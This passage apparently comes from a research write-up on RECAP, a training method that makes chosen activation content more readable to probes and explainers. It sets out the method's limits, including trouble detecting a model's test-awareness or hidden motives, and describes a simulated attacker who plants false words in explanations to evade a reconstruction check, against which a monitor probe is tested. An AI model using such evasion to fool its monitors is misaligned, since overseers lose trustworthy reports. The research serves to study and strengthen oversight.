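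The improved readability doesn't last unless training continues to use the heads. After 250 steps of further training without them, the probes' AUC fell from at least 0.98 to about 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to that of an ordinary model. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of the benefit. A developer would therefore have to keep using them through every later stage of training.

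RECAP also can't explain a model as it already is, because it produces a slightly different model whose chosen content is easier to read. That content may still have little effect on the model's behaviour, since replacing it in the activation barely changed what the target did. So a claim could be true of what the model stores but a poor account of how it reached its answer.

The most serious limitation is that someone must name the content in advance and supply correct labels for it. This is easy for words in a text but much harder for a model's suspicion that it is being tested or its hidden motives, since nobody knows when a model has them. Dingeto's monitor, a probe that checks the explainer's claims against the activation, had no advantage on words outside the chosen set.

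The probe was more reliable than the explanation for content inside the set. Dingeto simulated an attacker who replaced true words in an explanation with false ones, choosing those that least reduced the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, compared with 0.51, roughly chance, on the ordinary model. But an auditor who already knows which content to check could use the probe directly, without the written explanation. Free-text explanations are most useful for content that nobody thought to name, which RECAP does not protect.
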